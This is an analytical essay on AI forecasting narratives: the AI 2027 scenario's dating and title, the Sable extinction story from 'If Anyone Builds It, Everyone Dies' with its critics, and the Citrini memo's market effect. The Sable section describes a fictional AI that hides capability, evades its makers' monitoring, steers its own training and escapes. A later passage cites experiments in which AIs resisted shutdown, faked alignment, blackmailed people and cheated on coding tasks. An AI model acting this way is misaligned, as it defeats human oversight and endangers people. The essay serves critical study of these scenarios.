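Lifland has since explained that the team meant the scenario to represent Kokotajlo's view, since giving one person the final say seemed better than designing it by committee. The others were happy to help because they thought 2027 was plausible enough. That is a sensible way to write something together, and Lifland's attitude to the story looks a lot like Fleisher's endorsement. But "our best guess" implies that the whole team shared Kokotajlo's view. One co-author, commenting on *My AI predictions for 2027*, described the scenario as "roughly my 80th percentile aggressiveness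 prediction at the time". That means the co-author saw about an 80% chance that reality would fall short of the scenario, and few people would call such a scenario their best guess. "Daniel Kokotajlo's best guess, which the rest of us find plausible" would have been accurate for everybody.

### Critics of the model

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long analysis of the timelines forecast, one of five research supplements published with the story. That forecast estimated when a *superhuman coder* would arrive, an AI that could do an AI company's coding work about 30 times as fast and as cheaply as the company's human researchers.

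One of its two methods started from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model succeeds at it some fixed share of the time. The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes, at an 80 per cent success rate, and projected it upwards until it was long enough for a superhuman coder. They gave about 40 per cent of the weight to a curve on which the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before. The time needed for all the doublings together is

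4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into less than four years, so the curve reaches an infinite time horizon within that time no matter where it starts. A Reddit user tested this by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved later, to 2035.

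Titotal acknowledged that a curve that eventually breaks down can still be useful for a year or two. The more damaging complaint was that little supported this particular curve. The forecasters had treated the 10 per cent as certain and given only thin arguments for it, although the results depended heavily on it. Titotal drew six curves that were defensible on the same data, and their arrival dates for superhuman coders ranged from less than a year away to never.

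Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes and promised corrections. They still said superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility and challenged critics to build a better model. In July Lifland moved his AGI median from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model, so the criticism was substantive.

Publishing a bad model is not in itself dishonest. Honesty came into question in the argument that followed, when it emerged that the model had not produced the scenario's date. Oliver Habryka, who had been involved in the project, said that the timelines supplement had only vaguely informed the scenario, and compared the supplement to a rough calculation someone might do in the middle of a blog post. Another participant replied that most people he had talked to outside AI research were "extremely surprised" to hear this.

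Kokotajlo then explained how the team had used each supplement. They had imported the compute forecast directly into the story and used an early version of the supplement on AI goals to decide what the AIs wanted. He had used the timelines model mostly as a sanity check on a date he already held, though it had helped to push his median back. He thought Habryka's description was somewhat accurate but undersold the research. A member of the team estimated that the timelines model took about 5 per cent as much effort as the scenario.

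On the front page, the team said only that trend extrapolations, among other things, "informed" the scenario, which is true. But they surrounded the story with graphs and research papers, so readers will naturally suppose that somebody calculated the date and then wrote the plot. Readers outside the field can't check a forecasting model, so they judge it partly by how much work seems to have gone into it. The team could have prevented the misunderstanding with one sentence at the top of the supplement saying that Kokotajlo chose 2027 first and they modelled it afterwards.

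### Critics of the story and the year

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, called the scenario "a work of fiction, not a work of science". In its supplements, the forecasters all allowed that superhuman coding might come much later, possibly after 2050, and only one gave it even a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2027. Marcus's best point was that this uncertainty "never comes through in all the thrilleresque writing". He was right about the narrative itself, which gives dates without probabilities.

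Marcus's own arithmetic is less persuasive. He supposed that the story needs eight unlikely things to happen, gave each a 5 per cent chance, treated them as independent, and multiplied them to get about one chance in 26 billion. But the steps are connected. If AIs take over programming, faster research and government alarm both become much more likely. If each step had an 80 per cent chance once the earlier ones had happened, the same multiplication would give 17 per cent. The result depends almost entirely on numbers that Marcus made up. Titotal complained that the forecasters' date likewise depended on a 10 per cent figure they had made up.

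Marcus also described the story as a worst case, but the team did not think they were writing one. Planners can describe a worst case without expecting it, so the label hides what is unusual about this story, which is that Kokotajlo was describing roughly what he thought would happen if nothing unforeseen intervened.

Other readers objected to the choice of year. One told Lifland that picking the most likely year felt a bit disingenuous when Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, and that 2029 or 2030 would have been the natural choice. He also worried that if 2027 passed quietly, people would dismiss the team and miss the point. Lifland answered that using the most likely year was fine if it fell between roughly the 15th and 85th percentiles and the writers were open about it. A defender of the team added that it may be prudent to warn people about a serious danger that could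 come much sooner than they expect, even if it probably won't.

Lifland's rule seems about right, and by the team's accounts 2027 met the first half of it. An early date also has a practical justification, because people who prepare too soon lose less than people who prepare too late. But that only justifies saying "this could happen by 2027", which was true by anyone's estimate. Whether it was acceptable for the team to let readers think "they expect this in 2027" depends on how open they were, which is the second half of the rule.

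### A postponement that mixed two kinds of number

By November 2025 Kokotajlo was telling people "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though", and noted that his timelines had already been longer than 2027 when the scenario came out. Marcus treated this as a retreat in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House policy adviser, was angry at having taken the scenario seriously. Vice President JD Vance had also said he had read it, so confusion about the date had reached policymakers.

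On 22 November the team added a paragraph to the front page "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that they did not know when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication, and that their median forecasts had been somewhat later. This put the footnote's content where people would see it, but only seven months after publication and without giving the median dates.

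The paragraph did not prevent further confusion. The team released a new forecasting model in December 2025, and several newspapers reported on it in January 2026. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reprinted from the Guardian, said that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". It contrasted the scenario's date of 2027 for autonomous coding with a new estimate in the early 2030s, and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. But it did mention that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the team had expected longer. TechCentral.ie's *AI expert pushes back deadline for arrival of superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that the scenario had "predicted" the destruction of humanity, which happens in only one of its two endings. The worst error was in the business magazine Inc., where *AI Expert Predicted AI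 Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026) began by saying that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. That is wrong even about the story, in which the killing takes place in 2030.

AI Futures Project replied with a list of errors. Some articles had implied that the team was confident about 2027. Several had attributed the default dates on the new model's website to Kokotajlo, but those dates came from Lifland's settings. Reporters had also compared the old mode with the new model's output at its median settings, or with Kokotajlo's new median. If the forecaster in the table above publishes her mode one year and her median the next, a reporter who compares them will conclude that she has pushed the date back from 2027 to 2029, although she hasn't changed her mind.

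The team admitted that this mistake was "tricky" to avoid because they had not reported their old medians or their new mode very prominently. They then published the medians:

| When | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024, first draft | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026, press reports | December 2030 | January 2035 |

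Since publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved two or three years later, and Lifland's three or four. The most likely year had moved less. In an interview recorded early in 2026, Lifland said it was still around 2028 or 2029 for both of them. Reporters who wrote that the forecasts had moved later were right, but they got the size of the change wrong because they measured it from 2027, the year the team had put in the title, which was no one's median at the time of publication.

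### The forecasts shorten again

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compared the story's early chapters with events and found that progress on quantifiable measures had been about 65 per cent as fast as in the story. In July, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the estimate to about 75 per cent using newer data. At the 65 per cent pace, the step from automated coding to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029, or somewhat later if growth in computing power and staff slowed.

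In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecasts earlier. Coding agents had improved faster than they expected, and they had revised some of the model's settings to match. Kokotajlo's median for an *automated coder*, an AI that a company would rather keep than all of its human software engineers, went from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for AGI moved about a year and a half earlier. In the subtitle, they reminded readers that they had promised to update in both directions.

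Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, made a smaller change in August and judged that reality was going 70 to 90 per cent as fast as the story. This time each author published a separate forecast for the automated coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
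| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

The table shows that the three colleagues roughly agree on how soon it could happen but disagree by decades on how long it could take. A similar table under the title of *AI 2027* would have answered most of the complaints about its date.

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all of them now expected a *superhuman AI researcher* in 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their main reason was a METR report estimating that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate and that AI had caused most of the acceleration. The team calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put events about five months ahead of the scenario. Three months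 earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. The team's estimates of the chance that AGI would arrive before 2028 now ranged from 35 to 65 per cent.

The forecast is conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI development by much. The team stated this condition prominently near the top of the post but left it out of the subtitle, "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". This is a milder form of the original title's fault. The omission matters because the same post urges companies to pause. If they do, and 2027 passes without a superhuman AI researcher, people who have read only the headline will wrongly think the forecast failed, when in fact its condition was not met.

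### The title, the footnote and the text

A title like "AI 2027" doesn't assert anything, so it can't be a lie, but readers still draw conclusions from it. They assume that forecasters would name a website after a year only if they expected something to happen in it, and most will take "expected" to mean "thought more likely than not". Lifland agrees that the name made people focus on the timing more than the team had anticipated, and that it annoyed some readers who had assumed the year was a median forecast.

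There is no good evidence that the team chose the name to mislead. They held a survey, and Kokotajlo's first choice, "What 2027 Looks Like", echoed "What 2026 Looks Like", a successful set of predictions he had posted in 2021. In hindsight, he thinks only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better. Lifland says that how well the date would spread was not an explicit consideration, though he gave some weight to the importance of warning people that things could move very soon. The title was still misleading, and the team could have foreseen this. It misrepresented Kokotajlo's median forecast by about a year, which is minor, but Lifland's by about four years.

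The footnote was accurate and drew the distinction readers needed, but it relied on two statistical terms that many people don't know, and it used "somewhat longer" for both a one-year gap and a four-year gap. It referred readers to the timelines forecast for details, but as far as Kokotajlo could remember, that document gave medians for Lifland and Jurkovic and not for him. The footnote was also easy to miss. One critic who had written a long response to the scenario said somebody had to point it out to him, though he thought the problem was poor communication, not misrepresentation. After such complaints, the team moved the footnote up to the title. A careful reader could understand the position from the footnote, but "Kokotajlo's median is 2028, Lifland's is 2031" would have made it clear to other readers too, in fewer words.

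AI 2027's front page and its story should be judged separately. The sentences of the story, such as the one in which China steals the weights, are suppositions like those the engineer uses to run her drill, and nobody should hold the team to each of them. On the front page, the team were speaking for themselves. Kokotajlo could sincerely call the scenario his best guess, because he thought 2027 was the most likely year and wrote what he expected to follow. His co-authors could call it that only in a looser sense. The stated aim of predictive accuracy also appears sincere, since the team filled the story with figures that people could check, offered money for corrections, and published a grade of 65 per cent when the figures came in. Their worst omission on the site left readers thinking that the models had produced the date.

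These judgements rest on what the team believed and told their readers in April 2025, so they hold even though the scenario looked rash in January 2026 and prescient ten months later. If a superhuman AI researcher appeared in 2027, that would show the team had been right to take that year seriously, but the title would be no clearer about their medians. Similarly, the prisoner in Sartre's story still lied, although his comrade turned out to be in the cemetery. If 2027 ended without such a system, that would not show the team had been insincere, because even the invented forecaster, whose most likely year is 2027, gives that outcome a 70 per cent chance.

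The evidence that bears on their honesty dates from 2025. In February, before the scenario came out, Kokotajlo announced that his median had moved to 2028. He explained the difference between his mode and his median to Kevin Roose of the New York Times in an interview about the project, and Alexander told his blog's readers that the team's medians were later than the story. People hiding their real forecasts would probably not have made these statements. But most of the million or so visitors to the site in its first few weeks would not have seen them, and the team left those visitors to find the information in a footnote.

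## The extinction story in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligent AI whose title they mean as a literal forecast. One of its three parts is a story in which an AI named Sable causes human extinction. They say the story is not a prediction, whereas Kokotajlo's team asked readers to treat its story as a forecast and then had to explain the date. Yudkowsky and Soares vouch for their story's ending but for very little of what leads up to it.

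The title is a conditional forecast that omits one of its conditions, which is that companies train the AI by methods like today's. In *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 MIRI essay, Yudkowsky wrote that people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. Someone who has read only the title could easily think he considers the task impossible. This omission does less harm than the ones in the climate and epidemic cases because Yudkowsky and his coauthor, Nate Soares, expect the condition to hold.

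They also believe the forecast. In 2022 Soares put the chance of an AI catastrophe in our lifetimes above 90 per cent, and he corrected people who thought he was worried about a small chance of an enormous loss. The title is therefore sincere, and the authors have argued that people who expect extinction should say so openly. The story is harder to judge, because they think it very unlikely to happen as written.

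### The story of Sable

An AI company called Galvanic finishes training Sable, which has a long-term memory and reasons mostly in strings of numbers instead of words. Galvanic sets it to work on mathematics for sixteen hours across 200,000 chips. Sable's thoughts drift into a form that the company's alarms don't detect, and it finds a way to make the next round of training strengthen the thoughts it wants to keep. It could prove the Riemann hypothesis, still unproven when the book came out, but holds back to avoid attention. Sable escapes, gathers resources and builds a version of itself that specialises in biomedicine. A pandemic follows in several waves. In the story's last chapter, a superintelligence pushes technology close to the limits of physics, humanity dies, and the AI spreads among the stars.

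Yudkowsky and Soares explain these choices in an online supplement. *Why did you pick this setup?* says that a story can tie together the abstract arguments of the book's first part, and that some people find the danger more real when they picture one path to it. They set the story as close to the present as possible because the near future is easier to write about, but are uncertain whether anything like it will happen soon. They gave Galvanic some caution so that Sable would face a challenge. They also slowed down the middle of the story. *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?* explains that Galvanic could simply have told Sable to improve itself, and the plot could have jumped from its opening to its last chapter. They think this faster version is entirely plausible, but it would have felt less plausible to readers.

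Yudkowsky and Soares describe the resulting story as "more plausible, and thus less realistic", since they expect the real future to be full of strange details that nobody would accept in a story. This is candid, and the slow pace and the careful company both make things harder for Sable, so they didn't arrange the plot to favour their argument. But a reader who finds the story believable, or finds it silly, has learned little about how probable it is. Yudkowsky and Soares chose the details partly for believability, and people often rate a detailed story as likelier than its outcome alone, an error that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

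*Why did you write the ending in the way that you did?* calls the last chapter the authors' "actual best guess" about what is physically possible. In that chapter, the oceans boil because the AI uses them as coolant, and reactors burn hydrogen taken from stars. The authors add that it doesn't matter how close the AI gets to the limits of what is possible. Because the chapter ends one continuous story, a reader could easily miss that the authors stand behind it in a way they don't stand behind the pandemic.

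### Ten choices and a thousand paths

*One Extinction Scenario*, the supplement's introduction to the story, warns that a path soon becomes improbable even if each decision in writing it seemed plausible. For example, if the plot depends on ten choices, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right given that the earlier ones are, the chance that all ten are right is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent.

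The ending is more likely than the plot's 11 per cent unless every departure from the plot leads to safety. Suppose the future could take 1,000 equally likely paths and 900 of them end in extinction. Each path has a 0.1 per cent chance, so any particular story is almost certainly wrong, but extinction has a 90 per cent chance. "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" calls such an ending an "easy call" and the path to it a hard one.

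They are right that an outcome can be easier to predict than the path to it. If a dam breaks, an engineer can't predict which street will flood first, but she knows the water will run down the valley because she understands gravity and has a map. Describing how one street floods would give her no more reason to believe this.

One story likewise can't establish the 900. At most it shows that at least one path in the thousand ends in extinction. If an optimist writes an equally good story with a happy ending, that shows at least one path does not, and the number of fatal paths could still be anything from 1 to 999. Yudkowsky and Soares say that ten or a hundred stories might be more convincing, but they had no room for them. More stories would help less than the two suggest, because writers choose how their stories end, so a hundred stories by people who expect extinction would not be a fair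 sample of the thousand paths.

Even a correct count of the paths would not give the chance of extinction, because the paths need not be equally likely. If each of the 900 fatal paths had a 0.02 per cent chance and each of the other 100 had a 0.82 per cent chance, the chance of extinction would be 18 per cent.

It is more useful to ask, for each of the ten plot choices, what would happen if it went the other way. Some wouldn't change the ending. Sable could presumably be just as dangerous if Galvanic had given it chemistry problems instead of mathematics. Others decide the ending, such as whether the AI's goals conflict with human survival, whether it can escape its makers' control, and whether it can win. If seven of the ten choices are incidental and the other three each have an 80 per cent chance, and if people survive whenever any of those three goes differently, the chance of the ending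 is 0.8^3, or about 51 per cent, which is much more than 11 per cent and much less than 90.

The supplement sketches three other ways the story could begin. Researchers might find a better method of learning, progress might stall for a decade before a breakthrough, or AIs might improve gradually until they can push humans aside. These variations change only the incidental choices in the story. They show that the danger doesn't depend on one kind of AI, provided that the book's claims about goals, control and power are right.

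Yudkowsky and Soares agree that the case doesn't rest on the story. They write that the arguments in Part I "ultimately carry the case", and they invite unpersuaded readers to write their own detailed stories. In their experience, optimistic stories make the AI unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. Writing such a story is a good exercise, but only readers who already accept Part I will agree that those features are unrealistic.

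Soares has also argued for a high chance of extinction by listing the many things that must go right for humanity to survive. If five things must go right and each independently has an even chance, the chance of survival is about 3 per cent. Soares admits that this argument has the same weakness as Marcus's multiplication of the steps in AI 2027, which is that the items are connected. A world competent enough to solve one of the problems is more likely to solve the others, and he accepts that adding problems to the list can't push the chance of survival below the chance that he has misjudged human competence. If that chance were 20 per cent, and a competent world would solve every problem, humanity would have at least a 20 per cent chance of survival however long the list became.

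The path also matters to anyone deciding what to do. Windows on Theory's *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog post about several ways AI could go badly, points out that a measure against one danger can make another worse. Restricting powerful models to governments and trusted parties might keep them out of dangerous hands, but it could also concentrate power. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that if almost every path ends in extinction, nobody should build superintelligence until somebody knows how to do it safely. That answer depends entirely on the 900. A legislator who knew only Sable's story might reasonably ask instead for better alarms at companies like Galvanic.

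### Tiny machines as a lower bound

Yudkowsky had told a different extinction story for years before the book. In *AGI Ruin*, an AI gets internet access and emails DNA sequences to firms that make proteins to order. It bribes or persuades someone to mix the proteins in a beaker, where they form a microscopic factory. The factory builds "diamondoid bacteria", machines that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. These machines spread through the atmosphere, hide in people's blood and kill everyone at once.

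He called this his "lower-bound model" of how a powerful AI would kill everyone. A *lower bound* is a value that the true one cannot fall below. He meant that a superintelligence could do at least this well and might do better by means nobody has imagined, so the story is neither a prediction nor a worst case. But a lower bound is a stronger claim than an illustration. If the engineer says that a tank holds at least 100 litres and it holds 50, she is wrong. Similarly, if an AI couldn't build these machines, Yudkowsky's bound is wrong and he needs another one, although that wouldn't show that people are safe.

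In 2023 titotal, the physicist who later criticised the AI 2027 timelines model, investigated whether anyone could build such machines. Attempts to assemble diamond structures atom by atom had stalled at the first step, placing two carbon atoms on a carbon surface. The tool has to grip the atoms with bonds about as strong as those supposed to hold them in place afterwards, which titotal compared to laying bricks in gloves covered with superglue. The earlier post *Grey goo is unlikely* includes a related objection, that making atoms react in exactly the desired way requires something very much like an enzyme.

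This weakens the lower bound, because Yudkowsky supported it with analysis of what physics permits, and a machine can be physically possible even if there is no way to make it from a beaker of mail-order proteins. It doesn't prove that a superintelligence would fail where human laboratories stalled.

Yudkowsky replied that he had already mostly switched to saying "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" made people worry that nobody knows how to assemble diamond in this way. A covalent bond is a strong link in which atoms share electrons. titotal replied that ordinary bacteria are full of covalent bonds, and that protein chains are covalently bonded from end to end. In the discussion of *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, Yudkowsky answered that a structure fails at its weakest links, so steel beams joined with sticky tape are only as strong as the tape.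 He said that folded proteins keep their shape through forces more like static cling.

Yudkowsky had a point about weak links, but his comparison exaggerated the advantage of diamond. Other commenters noted that diamond is brittle and that bone resists cracking better than ordinary diamond does. One physicist estimated that the best engineered carbon composite would beat bone, tooth or spider silk by less than a factor of ten, far less than the difference in bond strength. Yudkowsky conceded that he had worded one of his phrases about biology badly and said he would stop using it. titotal worried more that readers who know some chemistry would hear such a phrase and dismiss everything else, leaving an audience of people who couldn't check the claims.

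For the book, Yudkowsky and Soares gave the lower bound better support. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* starts from algae, which are microscopic solar-powered factories that can copy themselves in less than a day. The supplement still mentions static cling, but it also discusses bone and wood, and it attributes diamond's advantage over wood mainly to the density and regularity of its bonds. Algae show that tiny self-copying factories can exist, but the old story also needed an AI that could soon redesign them to kill everybody, and algae don't show that this is possible.

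### Choosing a story the listener will accept

Some participants in the covalent-bond discussion thought Yudkowsky should use an example closer to existing biology. One participant said he had gotten people to take him seriously by describing an AI that develops new pandemic viruses, and suggested that ten pandemics a month would make the point. Yudkowsky replied that pandemics were not a valid substitute in his own argument, because an AI that killed everyone would lose the people who keep its computers running, and so must first be able to manufacture things for itself. He also worried that listeners would think of films in which people defeat the pandemic.

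Another commenter offered a version that addresses the first problem. When sceptics rejected tiny machines but insisted on a concrete example, he sometimes described a pandemic and a scarce medicine that delays the disease without curing it. The AI gives the medicine to a small workforce, which maintains the AI's hardware and builds new infrastructure while everyone else dies. He had tried this on fewer than ten people and thought they found it more convincing.

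A speaker can honestly choose the example a listener will find easiest to accept, provided the speaker also thinks it possible and it supports the same conclusion. A plain pandemic does not support the same conclusion, and Yudkowsky was right to say so, even though that example would have persuaded more people. The book's story uses both, with a pandemic in the middle and molecular machines at the end.

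Offering several routes can also strengthen the argument. In *For FAI*, a 2013 discussion of whether tiny machines were the best example to lead with, one commenter had always read tiny machines as one of a dozen options, and thought an AI would probably manage at least one. If each of twelve independent routes had a 20 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.8^12, or about 93 per cent. But if every route depends on the AI doing without human labour, and it can't, they all fail.

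An older illustration, the *paperclip maximiser*, has caused a similar confusion. In 2003 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligence whose highest goal is to make paperclips, so it turns the Earth, and then parts of space, into factories for them. The example illustrates the claims that high intelligence can serve any goal and that an AI need not hate people to destroy them, since, as Yudkowsky puts it in *AGI Ruin*, they are made of atoms it could use. Neither claim requires anyone to build an AI for a paperclip company, so a person who objects that no firm would be so foolish is treating the illustration as a forecast. A better objection would be that training tends to give AIs goals much closer to human ones, since the paperclips stand for any goal far removed from ours.

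### Does the story take the place of evidence?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of using fiction to cover a lack of evidence. The three run Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI, and they begin by saying that critics tell them their work will destroy the world. They have a stake in the matter, but their argument deserves an answer. They say that nearly every chapter of the book opens with an allegory or is itself a story. The chapter on why AIs will have the wrong goals contains about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and over 1,400 words about an imaginary AI named Mink, and cites almost no experiments.

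Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes predictions about today's systems as well as superintelligence, and they doubt that Yudkowsky and Soares have one. They don't demand proof from an existing superintelligence. They note that millions of people use AIs every day and rarely, if ever, catch them plotting murder. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that friendly behaviour is weak evidence, because companies train chatbots to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could also discount a co-worker's gift of home-made cookies, because it might be part of a plot to poison the office.

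S.K., a LessWrong user who answered the essay point by point, calls Yudkowsky's love of metaphor an unfortunate quirk that makes his arguments look weaker than they are. In S.K.'s short summary of the first six chapters, which uses no parables, companies can't understand an AI's thinking well enough to know why it acts, its goals will at best match what training rewarded rather than what its makers intended, and a superintelligence with such goals would defeat us. S.K. reads the Sable chapters as only exploring how it might win. S.K. adds that no current AI could survive without people, so one with bad goals would gain nothing by attacking now.

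The summary shows that the book has an argument apart from its story, which answers the charge that the story is all there is, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. Yudkowsky and Soares offer some in their supplement, including cases in which AIs blackmailed people, cheated on coding tasks and encouraged users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues say that all of this is recognisably human behaviour, and so is evidence against the theory that AIs have alien drives. S.K. replies that GPT-4o's spiral-obsessed persona is hard to call human, and that human drives would be little comfort anyway, given what people have done to each other.

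The two sides could agree on how to weigh such evidence. Suppose a reader gives the theory even odds, and thinks that an AI would misbehave badly in a given test 5 per cent of the time if the theory is true and 1 per cent if it is false. One bad result should raise her credence to 83 per cent, while one good result should lower it only to 49. So Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably treat blackmail as stronger evidence than friendliness. But after a hundred good results in independent tests, with no bad ones, her credence should be below 2 per cent. Conversations with the same chatbot are far from independent, so a million pleasant ones are much weaker evidence than a million independent tests, though still some evidence.

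S.K.'s point about AIs biding their time changes these numbers. If a dangerous AI would behave well until it could win, good behaviour is about equally likely under either theory, so it is weak evidence for either. Yudkowsky accepts this and argues in *AGI Ruin* that some failures may not appear until an AI can already kill everyone. A claim can be true and still be hard to test in time, as the engineer would say of her dam. But she can inspect the concrete, and Yudkowsky allows that researchers could deliberately provoke some dangerous behaviour in the laboratory beforehand, although he doubts they would anticipate all of it. He and Soares could fairly respond to Barnett and colleagues by writing down in advance what they expect such experiments to find and which results would make them less confident.

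The disclaimer on the story creates a smaller problem of the same kind. When a critic finds a flaw in the plot, the authors can reply that Sable had other options. That is a good reply if the critic has attacked an incidental choice, such as the emails to a laboratory, but not if the critic argues that an AI couldn't run its own power stations and chip factories. That objection applies to every route to extinction in which the AI survives.

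### Sable on video

AI in Context, the video channel of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, retold the story in a 40-minute film that also covered the book's main arguments. The channel's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists each change it made and the reason for it. The channel cut some details because the film was short, and others because it wanted Sable to resemble a more capable version of existing AIs.

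| In the book | In the video | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Sable runs as one mind across hundreds of thousands of chips | It runs as many separate copies | Simplicity; likeness to current AI |
| It reasons in strings of numbers | It reasons in the units of text that current models use | Simplicity; likeness to current AI |
| It shapes its thoughts so that later training strengthens them | It retrains itself directly | Simplicity; likeness to current AI |
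| It works on a large set of mathematics problems, and the pandemic has several waves | The makers simplified or cut such plot points | Simplicity |

With these changes, the makers wanted to show that AI might become dangerous without a major breakthrough in its design. They say they weren't criticizing the book's realism. The retelling illustrates the difference between a path and an outcome, since it changes many of the story's mechanisms but keeps the danger. It isn't evidence that the outcome is robust, because the makers already knew how the story ended.

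Making Sable reason in text may also affect more than the channel's reasons suggest. In the book, Galvanic's alarm fails because Sable's thoughts have drifted into a new kind of language. The video's Sable is more familiar but should also be easier to catch, because its reasoning leaves a record that its makers can at least try to read. To judge how likely the story is, a viewer would need to know how well such monitoring works.

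The companion page, 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, links to several critiques of the book, including the one by Barnett and colleagues, and lists research under the heading "How Realistic Is the Sable Story?" The research includes experiments in which AIs resisted being shut down, pretended to share their developers' aims or seemed to notice that they were being tested. These experiments make individual steps of the plot more credible, but they don't measure the chance that one AI would take all the steps and succeed. That chance depends on how often each behaviour occurs outside the laboratory and how often people would stop it.

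## The Citrini memo and the February 2026 share sell-off

On Sunday 22 February 2026, a small investment research firm called Citrini Research published "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", a story in which AI ruins the American economy. Many of its readers managed money and could act on it the next morning. Share prices fell on Monday. By Wednesday, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) had suggested that this might be the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

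### The memo from June 2028

Citrini's founder, James van Geelen, wrote the piece with Alap Shah, a technology entrepreneur and investor. Their preface, which OODA Loop's *THE 2028 GLOBAL INTELLIGENCE CRISIS* reproduces, includes the sentence "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction." They hoped to leave readers better prepared for "left tail risks", meaning unlikely outcomes at the bad end of the range. The rest takes the form of a memo written in June 2028, looking back on a crisis that has already happened. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Ghost GDP,' a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, gives most of its steps:

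1. AI agents become good enough to do office work, and companies lay people off to protect their profits. At first profits rise, and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, climbs to 8,000.
2. The people who lost their jobs spend less. White-collar workers hold about half of American jobs and account for roughly three quarters of discretionary spending. The AIs' output counts towards national income, but little of the money reaches households, so the authors call it "ghost GDP".
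3. Companies that are losing sales cut costs by buying more AI and laying off more people.
4. Meanwhile, AI agents do people's shopping. They compare every price and avoid card fees of 2 to 3 per cent, which ruins businesses that relied on customers being too busy to look around. Travel booking sites go first, then insurers and delivery apps.
5. Home owners with excellent credit records can no longer pay their mortgages, and software companies default on loans from private lenders.

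In the memo's scenario, unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent by June 2028 and the S&P 500 has fallen 38 per cent from its peak in October 2026. *Meet Alap Shah* (Das, 2026) describes another part of the scenario, in which foreign clients cancel their contracts with Indian software firms and the rupee loses 18 per cent against the dollar.

### Monday 23 February

The S&P 500 fell 1 per cent on Monday and the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 1.7 per cent, or 822 points. The meal-delivery company DoorDash and American Express, both in the memo, each fell more than 6.5 per cent. Nazareth's *Stocks hit by AI-disruption fears as IBM tumbles* connected the falls in technology, delivery and payment shares with Citrini's report.

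Investors had plenty of other news to react to. On Saturday President Trump had raised a new tariff on imports from 10 to 15 per cent. Anthropic had announced AI tools that competed with established software companies, and a snowstorm had cancelled thousands of flights. The Associated Press report *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs and investors dump potential AI losers* (Choe, 2026) covered all of this without mentioning Citrini. Most of the figures below come from Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026), which doesn't mention Citrini either.

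| Company | Fall | Connection with the memo | Other possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.1% | AI weakens software companies | Anthropic said its AI could modernise COBOL, an old programming language that runs mainly on IBM computers |
| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | AI weakens software companies | Anthropic's new tool for finding security flaws |
| KKR | 8.9% | Software companies default on private loans | A rival fund manager, Blue Owl, had restricted withdrawals |
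| Capital One | 8.8% | Card fees and high earners' spending collapse | General worry about AI and tariffs |
| Expedia | 7.4% | Travel booking sites go first | The snowstorm and tariffs |
| American Express | 7.2% | The memo names it | General worry about AI and tariffs |
| DoorDash | over 6.5% | The memo names it | General worry about AI and tariffs |

IBM's shares had the most dramatic fall, their worst in a day since 2000, but this is poor evidence of the memo's effect because Anthropic's announcement explains it so well. The falls in DoorDash and the card companies are better evidence, since neither tariffs nor a COBOL tool obviously threatens those businesses.

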